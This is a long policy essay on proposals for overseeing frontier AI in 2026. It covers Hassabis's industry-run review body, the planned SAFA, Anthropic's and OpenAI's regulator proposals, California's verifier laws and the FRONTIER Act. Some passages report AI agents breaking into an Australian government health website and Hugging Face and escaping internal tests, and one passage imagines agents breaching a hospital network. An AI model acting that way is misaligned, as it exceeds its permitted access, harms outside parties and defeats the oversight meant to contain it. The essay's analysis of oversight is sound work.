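The essay quickly won praise from people who rarely agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, endorsed the idea, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Kahn also listed Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box as supporters.

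The most surprising favourable response came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump who generally opposed anything resembling a licence for AI models. He thought the idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. In the same week, he attributed a strong new Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, to America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

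In these reported comments, no one promised to pay for the body, hand over a model or accept an unfavourable verdict. Musk's wording left him free to reject almost every detail later. In a Bloomberg interview reprinted by the Los Angeles Times, Hassabis said he had discussed the plan with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and found it "very compatible" with Amodei's ideas. But Amodei had called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block unsafe models, while Hassabis was proposing a body that would be voluntary at first. Another AI leader, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, warned that industry consensus would not be enough without the government.

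Some outsiders were hostile to the proposal. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that would race ahead regardless of the harm.

### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who directs research at the AI safety non-profit LawZero, accepted that there was a practical argument for starting with voluntary review. But in comments quoted by Kahn, he objected that Hassabis's plan lacked "a clear and precise roadmap" for making the review compulsory. Bengio wanted independent auditors, too, to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

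Hassabis's essay partly answers this by requiring the assessment to prove effective and robust before it becomes a legal requirement. This makes some sense, because a test that wrongly fails safe models would do far more damage as a legal requirement than as advice. The essay also envisages outside auditors, though mainly to help test models and develop new tests, whereas Bengio wanted them to determine whether companies were complying.

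But Hassabis did not define "effective" or "robust", or say who would judge or by when. The companies would help write the tests, and they would have an obvious interest in finding that the tests needed more work. A roadmap could reduce this problem without fixing the outcome in advance. For example, it might give the supervising agency two years to decide and list the evidence the agency must consider, such as how often the tests missed a danger that came to light after release.

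Bengio's objection is strong, but answering it would have been politically risky. In May, Trump had dropped a planned executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before release. The draft stated that it created no mandatory licensing, but Sacks worried that its voluntary review could one day become compulsory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, and he reportedly called Trump on the morning of the planned signing to object. Hassabis's plan openly included a move from voluntary to compulsory review. Setting a firm date for that move would have satisfied Bengio, but it might well have lost Sacks's support.

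### The White House version

The cancellation in May caught Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials off guard. He worried that AI-led cyberattacks could badly disrupt the banking system. When Trump signed the slimmer order in June, Bessent defended it to senators as "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop. By mid-July he had helped develop a proposal that went further.

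The Treasury's plan would have created an independent AI regulator, similar to FINRA, that reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it within a week of Hassabis's essay, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal (2026) reprinted. The plan had much in common with Hassabis's but gave Wall Street a larger role. Financial firms that wanted protection from AI-enabled attacks would have set safety standards jointly with the AI companies.

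Thomas observed that the SEC, the proposed supervisor, has more experience of supervising SROs than any other agency but lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for classified work that it would need to judge a model's cyber or biological dangers. He preferred to build a supervisor out of CAISI. The proposal did not settle what the tests would cover, who would pay for them or how far the SEC's authority over AI companies would extend. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, argued that such choices would decide whether the regulator worked.

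In August officials circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for the developers of state-of-the-art models, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. During the week of 17 August, Trump telephoned Mark Zuckerberg, who objected to the plan. Zuckerberg argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to scrap the plan outright, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that he thought a delay of "even a month" could put America's lead over China at risk. If that report is correct, he was objecting to a delay about as long as the review Hassabis proposed.

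In early September the White House was still considering both the body modelled on FINRA and a voluntary scheme like the age ratings that the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, gives films. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, concluded that officials were debating how much self-regulation to have and no longer whether to have it.

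By the middle of the month Trump had declined to set up the FINRA-style group. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of why. Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk had each spoken to Trump. They were concerned about who would be chosen for the body, thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and preferred the administration's existing approach. In 李's account, cited earlier, Zuckerberg and Huang objected in public, but the Journal's sources described private conversations. Musk took part in these even though he had praised Hassabis's framework in July.

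The fear of concentrated power should be taken seriously, because a body that can keep a model off the market can badly hurt a company, and the developers with the largest testing teams would have the most influence over the early tests. Hassabis's proposal had two partial safeguards, an independent majority on the board and secret tests that the body would later write itself. But he never explained who would choose the independent members, so his critics could reasonably imagine a board friendly to Google. As a remedy, Thomas had suggested requiring candidates to win majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members.

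Vice President JD Vance was among those suspicious of the companies' motives. He told reporters that AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him a bit like a Trojan horse. Officials also complained that they struggled to build consensus when the industry was divided and chief executives called the president directly.

### The position in December 2026

No revived version of the draft order was publicly known by early December. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September kept the idea of outside checks but left out the shared body. Each company hires its own auditor, so two similar models may not face the same test. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The milestones that officials and the signatories announced on 3 December also apply to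 each company separately. Under one, reported by CNA, an independent committee of each company's board will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

Trump's June order required a separate federal framework for voluntary testing. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

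Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and became chair of Google DeepMind, saying he would devote more time to policy. On 4 December, King Charles III launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, and Hassabis was the most prominent technology figure backing them, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The drafters did not intend the principles to shape a future regulatory system.

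The next chance for federal backing of such a body may come from Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The group had 120 days from early October to study AI's risks and existing law and recommend a federal response, which puts its deadline around the start of February 2027. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, as The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* notes, so he has led the agency that supervises FINRA. He has given little sign of wanting an AI equivalent of FINRA. In an interview days before his appointment, described in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he rejected a pause in development and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could already deal with harm from AI.

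## A body run by the companies without government supervision

After the White House's draft order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for SAFA, which no public agency would supervise. It would keep some of Hassabis's design, including benchmarks for deciding which models to examine. But its authority would come only from the companies that agreed to follow it.

### What the companies have confirmed

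OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working together and credited the idea to Hassabis's July proposal, The Straits Times reported. The confirmation establishes little beyond these two points.

Unnamed people who spoke to The Information are the source for SAFA's name, its functions, the candidates to lead it, its launch date and the decision to proceed without government oversight. Stan noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the story. Other outlets repeated it from the same report, so their coverage does not make it more certain.

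The start date of the work is also unclear. The Information reported that the talks predated Amodei's essay of 12 September, and they may go back to July or earlier, when Hassabis was briefing rival developers. By late September a working group was discussing who should lead the body and what it should do, according to 李.

### What SAFA would do

According to 李, the plan gives SAFA four main functions. SAFA would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments, and qualify independent auditors.

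"Support" for testing could mean helping outside testers, as 李 describes, or helping developers test their own models, as ETV Bharat describes. Outside testers often need access that developers would prefer not to give, so SAFA could help by setting terms of access for all its members. Developers already have access to their own models and mainly need good tests. If SAFA only supplied those tests, it would do much the same work as the Frontier Model Forum.

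SAFA's incident rules could go further than the Forum's agreement, under which sharing is voluntary. SAFA would have to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and decide who receives the report. A case in Australia shows why the recipient matters. After an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, the Australian government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A rule that sent reports only to SAFA and its members would not have required anyone to inform the Australian government.

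The official review of that incident also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. A company has more reason to report a near miss if nobody can use the report against it in court. SAFA could promise to keep reports confidential, but only a legislature could give them legal protection.

The commitments SAFA would spell out include a recent one by Anthropic and OpenAI to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. One company might let evaluators examine models during training and publish their findings, while another might show them only finished models and require its approval for every report. Both could claim to have kept the promise. A shared definition would let outsiders compare the companies, but it would bind them only if falling short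 had consequences.

By qualifying auditors, SAFA would fill a gap left by existing industry bodies. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital technologies, has also called for certified auditors and minimum testing standards like those in accounting, as reported in The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Financial auditors check a company's figures against existing rules, whereas SAFA would be deciding who was competent to check frontier models while it was still writing the rules.

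Another problem is that SAFA's three founders will probably choose their auditors before it has qualified any. As signatories of the White House accord, they are due to hire external auditors by the end of December, around the time SAFA's planners hoped to launch it.

### The people considered to lead it

The working group discussed candidates for chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Joe Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI.

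ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive and contacted Prabhakar as another possible head. According to 李, however, the group had not yet approached some people on the list, and not everyone on it was necessarily still under consideration. None of the candidates is publicly known to have accepted a post.

The list suggests that the companies wanted someone whom officials in both parties would take seriously. A chief executive with contacts in Washington might persuade an agency to use SAFA's standards, but could not do the job of a public supervisor.

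The scientific candidates have the right expertise, but like most people in this field, they have conflicts of interest. METR might want to become one of SAFA's qualified auditors, in which case Barnes would be advising the body that judged her own organisation. Christiano has ties to a company SAFA would oversee and to the government office whose work SAFA might duplicate. SAFA could reduce these problems by making advisers give up their other roles or stay out of particular decisions.

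### What the planners had not decided

Whether SAFA would test models itself was still undecided in late September. Some members of the working group wanted to add tests to those CAISI already ran. They had not decided how to divide the work or avoid duplication, 李 reported.

SAFA would need a modest expert staff to write rules and qualify auditors. If it also tested models, it would need computing power, secure premises and people who could keep up with the developers' own researchers. Cyber and biological tests might also require classified information, which CAISI is better placed to handle. One sensible division would be for CAISI to run the tests that touch on national security and for SAFA to run the rest, such as checking whether an agent stays inside its test environment. But SAFA would then depend on a government office for evidence about some of the worst dangers.

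Membership was undecided too. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to cover Meta or many open-source developers, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how SAFA could apply its standards to a company that had not joined, such as Meta, unless the company consented or a government, customer or insurer insisted. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

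Stan pointed out that the planners had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers either. If a member's agents broke into a hospital's network during a test and the member failed to report it by SAFA's deadline, SAFA could publish the breach, suspend the company or expel it. Expulsion would reduce the company's sales if hospitals and banks bought models only from members in good standing. Otherwise, the company could leave SAFA and go on selling the same model.

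### SAFA's status from October to December 2026

According to an aggregator page in early October, the companies had formally launched SAFA with Microsoft and Amazon as supporters. No established news outlet is known to have confirmed this. It is also hard to reconcile with the timetable reported less than two weeks earlier, when the group was still considering people it had not approached. It is safest to assume that SAFA remained a plan in early December, with its target date still open.

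Meanwhile, the White House accord gave the companies another place to negotiate standards. Its six signatories are to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", a provision that the Center for AI Safety thought could prove the most important in the document. The accord covers more companies than the three that planned SAFA, but the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed the earlier joint body and may also resist strict common rules under the accord.

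The milestones the White House announced on 3 December include no role for SAFA. By the end of the month, each company is to announce a process for monitoring its models in critical areas, so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", CNA reported. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The signatories will already have done part of SAFA's job if they write these standards together, but the case for a shared body will be stronger if each company writes its own.

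Britain may produce a competing set of rules. Its AI Security Institute planned to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Two of their aims, quick incident reporting and independent checks on developers, overlap with SAFA's planned functions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed AI risks with Amodei and Hassabis in late November. On 4 December, executives from all three SAFA companies attended the launch of King Charles's voluntary principles. The National reported that under these principles, developers and the businesses that deploy AI would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. None of this rules out SAFA, but the companies may find it harder to justify another body if they already have to follow several sets of rules.

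### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave the companies a broader reason to cooperate. He argued that the AI industry should slow down and proposed three steps, which the news agency ANI summarised as embedding outside evaluators in each company, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026).

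Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. It promised third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to the post by Amodei that ETV Bharat quoted. Permanent access gives evaluators a better chance of catching dangerous behaviour during training or internal use, which they may miss if they can see a model only shortly before release.

This step does not require a joint body, but one could improve it. If Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and sets their terms, outsiders have to trust Anthropic's choice. SAFA could qualify the evaluators, give them the same rights at every member company and protect them from dismissal for reporting bad news. These tasks fit the functions its planners reportedly had in mind.

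The second step depends much more on a joint body. Companies that want to slow down together must agree on what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last and how each could check that the others had complied. SAFA's common tests and qualified auditors could supply some of the evidence, but its reported functions do not include setting the pace of development. The Center for AI Safety noted that Amodei thought the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law to let the companies hold such discussions. On his account, then, companies could not safely carry out the second step without government action.

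SAFA would contribute least to the third. Other countries might use its test methods, but three American companies cannot negotiate limits for China or any other country. The US government also seemed reluctant to hand this work to international bodies. In October, Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore that the new cybersecurity reality could not be "turned over to the international institutions", according to The Straits Times.

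Hassabis thought the essay pointed in the right direction but its details needed working through, according to a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. SAFA could help with many of those details, particularly who inspects a developer and what they may see, but it would do little to make a developer stop.

### The case for starting without the government

Three companies can agree on rules faster than a legislature can pass them. According to Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that fast-changing industry practices could reduce cybersecurity risks and prevent a competitive "race to the bottom". Australia's government announced mandatory protections for frontier AI in November, but without a draft law, a starting date or a threshold for deciding which companies were covered. If SAFA launched on schedule, it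 could be testing a reporting rule before Australia had finished drafting one.

Speed was more valuable because US legislation was unlikely. According to 李, Congress was moving slowly before the November midterm elections, and the White House was waiting for the industry to agree first. A company that waited for a supervised body might have waited indefinitely. Supporters of SAFA can therefore fairly compare it with existing rules rather than with an ideal regulator.

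Government testing can also stop for political reasons. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration had blocked US developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October. A private body with its own testers or a pool of qualified auditors could continue some checks during such a dispute. The administration could presumably restrict these checks too, but that would mean interfering with American companies checking one another's safety.

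Finally, the companies could try out rules that a government might later make compulsory. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A year of incident reports would show whether a deadline was realistic and whether the definition of an incident covered the serious cases. Lawmakers could then copy the parts that worked. If SAFA's members wrote its rules into their safety frameworks, California could probably enforce some of them under SB 53, without a new law.

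### The objection that self-regulation is not enough

Stan reported that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in late September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. She also listed Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics of self-policing for his remarks at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Microsoft now builds and sells AI, and Meta is a frontier developer, so hostility to the technology industry does not explain the two men's view.

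The objection is strongest when a rule would place a heavy burden on developers. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, demanded one such rule in an open letter on 13 October. They wanted developers to keep frontier models off external networks at first, under independent oversight, and argued that voluntary commitments were insufficient. The rule might have stopped the agents that reached Hugging Face, but it would also slow down testing and prevent some useful experiments. SAFA's members would have to impose these burdens on themselves while non-members avoided them.

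The scientists also called for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. SAFA might write equally good reporting rules, but its members would have an interest in keeping the reports private, because publication would embarrass the company responsible and might expose it to lawsuits. A government can require publication even if the company objects.

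Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflected engineering failures, not existential risks. If he is right, an industry body may be a good place to start, since the companies' engineers know how their test environments failed. But poor engineering can still harm people outside the company, and a company can save money by neglecting engineering. His argument therefore supports having engineers write the rules more than letting their employers decide whether to follow them.

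The three companies do not appear to think self-regulation is enough either. Hassabis's original plan included federal oversight. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulatory body, and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. The dispute is over whether a private body would make binding rules more or less likely.

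A body run by the companies could make government regulation less likely by giving politicians an excuse to wait. A legislator who opposes regulation could say that the industry had dealt with the problem, and one who supports it would have to start from a text the companies wrote. In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation. Australia and Britain kept developing their own plans after SAFA became public, so the proposal evidently did not satisfy them. This is limited reassurance that governments won't wait, because SAFA had not yet produced any rules they could point to. It is even weaker evidence about Washington, where the White House had settled for a voluntary accord.

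SAFA's founders could reduce this risk in its charter. They could publish its rules and how often members broke them, commit to accepting a public supervisor as soon as the law provided one, and set a date for outsiders to judge whether the voluntary system was working. The companies could do all of this without waiting for the federal government, and refusing would strengthen the suspicion that they preferred self-regulation to the government oversight they had asked for.

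## A public agency or independent verifiers instead of an industry body

In June 2026, before Hassabis published his essay, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed giving the main role in frontier AI oversight to a public agency. Other proposals would divide the work among independent organisations and have a government decide which are qualified. Supporters of both approaches think companies should not control the body that judges them.

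### Amodei's agency with the power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay dated 10 June, Amodei called for an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wanted frontier models to go through technical testing and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that failed.

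Anthropic had previously asked for much less, supporting laws that made developers disclose their tests and report incidents. Amodei said this was because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought Mythos had settled the question for cyberattacks and that biological risks might soon follow.

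A framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay would cover companies that develop models needing more than 10^25 floating point operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, work with the developer's most capable models and publish a review stating where it disagreed.

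Axios described Amodei's agency as able to block a release from its first day. The framework is more cautious: it sets out blocking powers as options and suggests that lawmakers could start with something lighter. Under the main option, the agency could act in four situations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
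- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine or bar the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already on the market.

Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for every penalty and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. With those limits, the agency would be weaker than the FAA comparison suggests. The FAA judges whether an aircraft design is safe, whereas this agency would mainly check that a competent outsider had examined the model and step in if the examination had gone badly.

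### OpenAI's stronger CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out eight days before Amodei's essay, on the day Trump signed his executive order. OpenAI wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent, with its own legal powers and adequate funding. Under the proposal, the director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. CAISI could hire quickly and offer competitive pay, and security agencies would give it staff, data and access to classified computers.

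Once CAISI had the capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not stop a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then disclose the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

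OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, but that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than one gatekeeper. It proposed that CAISI certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine developers' work between releases. Their first priorities would include powerful models used only inside companies and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Federal agencies would stop using frontier models without a recognised evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

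The two companies also differ on state law. OpenAI proposed that Congress build on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and then override state laws that regulate the same risks, which would give developers one set of rules. Anthropic would allow an override only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only for the functions that Congress had taken over. This difference matters most if the federal system turns out weak. Under OpenAI's plan, a future Congress could underfund CAISI after the override had stopped California from enforcing its own law.

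*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, objects that most of what would make OpenAI's system work does not exist yet. The missing parts include the threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing, and policymakers would have to build many of them.

### Why the same companies back a joint body

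Anthropic and OpenAI are also planning SAFA with Google. Neither appears to have explained publicly how SAFA would fit with its June proposal, but their statements suggest that they see private testing as a first step towards public rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent". He wrote that everyone at the frontier agreed third parties should test AI systems and use the tests to develop standards that "feed into policy", Axios reported. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for legal certainty so that developers can share evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, and SAFA would need the same protection.

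This explanation is convincing for writing rules, because a public agency could adopt SAFA's test methods or its definition of an incident and save years of work. It is less convincing for certifying assessors, a job that OpenAI wanted CAISI to do and that SAFA's planners reportedly want SAFA to do. If SAFA started first, CAISI would inherit a list of assessors that the companies had approved, and removing any of them would be awkward. The companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance that SAFA's approvals would lapse once a public certifier was ready.

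In the Financial Times, Altman also proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage to make them comply. OpenAI's domestic blueprint gives CAISI no comparable leverage over OpenAI.

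### Keeping industry money away from the rules

Vinh Nguyen (formerly chief AI officer at the NSA), Elham Tabassi (formerly chief AI adviser at NIST) and Kat Duffy raised a different concern in their July article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They accepted that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer but thought its internal design was the hard part. They listed five unresolved questions.

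1. **Independence.** The companies would pay their own examiners, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. A board with a majority of public members may not be enough, because those members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.
2. **National security.** An organisation with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets. If the government handled this badly, the body could become an arm of the intelligence services, or it could leave dangerous capabilities unexamined.
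3. **Legitimacy.** Allied governments would hesitate to accept an American body funded by industry. The public would not trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
4. **Access and talent.** Developers decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time, and private companies employ more and more of the people who know how to test frontier models.
5. **Measurement.** Scientists have not settled how to assess these models.

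Their main remedy was to split the work into three separately funded parts. One group would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", without money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering body such as MLCommons could build to make different evaluators' results comparable. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. The article's example pairs RAND, a research institute used to classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

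Each company would sign a multi-year agreement that tied its funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not keep paying but quietly withdraw access after a bad result. A small group of intelligence staff with security clearances would help improve the tests but not write them. From the start, the evaluators would sort their findings into public ratings, confidential reports for the developer and classified details.

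Nguyen and his co-authors would also certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score, because models change so often. This is sensible given the state of testing, but as with other process standards, a company could comply and still produce an unsafe model.

The article's plan also has no identified source of neutral funding, and CAISI's small budget suggests that Congress might not provide it. Nor does the plan make anyone responsible for punishing a developer that ignored a bad evaluation. A federal supervisor could do this, but much would then depend on which supervisor was chosen.

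### Regulatory markets

Independent verification organisations come from an idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They thought governments could not keep up with AI's pace, complexity and global reach, and wanted a market that would draw money and talent into regulation.

In a regulatory market, a government decides what result it wants, for example a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars, and private regulators compete to find good ways of achieving it. Every company that builds or uses the technology must buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can choose which one. Hadfield and Clark distinguished this from self-regulation because the government, not the company, sets the outcome.

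The idea has gained supporters since then. In June, Amodei listed it as one way to organise the mandatory testing he proposed. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which Hadfield and Clark developed the scheme further, reports that even Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, came to advocate a market in AI testing companies.

They conceded there that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk is a hard case. A government can count car crashes and see within a year or two which private regulators are doing badly, but it cannot wait for engineered pandemics to judge them the same way. If no disaster happens for five years, the verifiers may have done excellent work or just been lucky.

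### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on independent assessment. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of them, SB 813, said the state was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that supported both bills, called them complementary.

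SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for these organisations and procedures for removing bad verifiers. Each applicant submits the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, so the state approves the verifier but does not write the tests. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

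The law does not require any developer to hire a verifier, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Early versions gave developers a strong reason to do so, because a developer could have used an approved organisation's certificate as a defence in court if the certified model later hurt someone. Legislators first weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped the presumption. Under the law as signed, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

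Removing the defence stopped companies from using a certificate they might have got too easily to defend against injured people's claims. But it also removed much of the demand for verifiers. A developer may still hire one to reassure customers or insurers, though probably not if it expects a bad report.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the same agency before selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors must have no interest or relationship that would impair their independence.

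Legislators loosened some of these rules before passing the bill, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

The scope of a covered audit also changed, from whether a model met the minimum safety requirements of state law in an earlier version of SB 813 to the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply in the final text. A verifier must still show skill in judging the risks of AI models to be designated, but the audits reserved for registered auditors are closer to an inspection of paperwork.

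### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte dated 22 July, would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This requirement would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A lower tier of developers would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks.

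Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from an earlier example, is large enough to need a verifier. On 1 March its verifier finds that the safeguards on biology questions are too weak, and sends its report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time. Alder has until 15 March to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. By 31 March Alder must send that judgement to the Under Secretary with its own report, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

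Alder would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it denied the verifier access or failed to report. The bill sets no separate penalty for declining a recommended fix, although the Under Secretary might be able to make some fixes mandatory by regulation. If the verifier concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, its development or Alder's internal use of it.

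The Hugging Face break-in shows how much reporting duties depend on definitions. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports of critical incidents involving deployed models, which might not include agents that escaped during an internal test. Anthropic's framework counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, it would have covered the break-in only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that greatly raised the risk of catastrophe. Both companies wrote their plans before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a frontier model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of tracing it to its own agents.

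The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers. The Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheap to train, small developers that trained them would fall outside the law until Congress changed it. Anthropic's plan starts with a computing threshold ten times lower and has the agency review the criteria every year.

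| Proposal | Writing rules | Testing against them | Certifying testers | Punishing breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Congress sets duties; developers write their own frameworks | Developers and independent evaluators, perhaps later an agency | An agency might license or rate evaluators | An agency, possibly only through the courts |
| OpenAI | Congress sets duties; CAISI writes assessment standards | CAISI before release, certified assessors periodically | CAISI | Unspecified penalties; CAISI cannot block a release |
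| Council on Foreign Relations article | A group with no industry money | Public-interest institutions | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers propose methods; the state sets criteria for verifiers | Verifiers, if a developer hires them | California's Government Operations Agency | The agency can remove auditors, but developers need not take part |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary sets minimum requirements; verifiers propose methods | Licensed verifiers | Under Secretary | Attorneys general through the courts; commerce secretary in an emergency |

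### An agency's staff and its political masters

The most practical objection to a public agency is that the government may not find the people to run it. CAISI already lacks money and stable leadership. OpenAI proposes expanding CAISI's duties only as its staff and budget grow, which is reasonable. But OpenAI's blueprint also lets a developer go ahead whenever CAISI runs out of time. Congress could then end mandatory evaluation in practice, without repealing it, by keeping CAISI short of staff.

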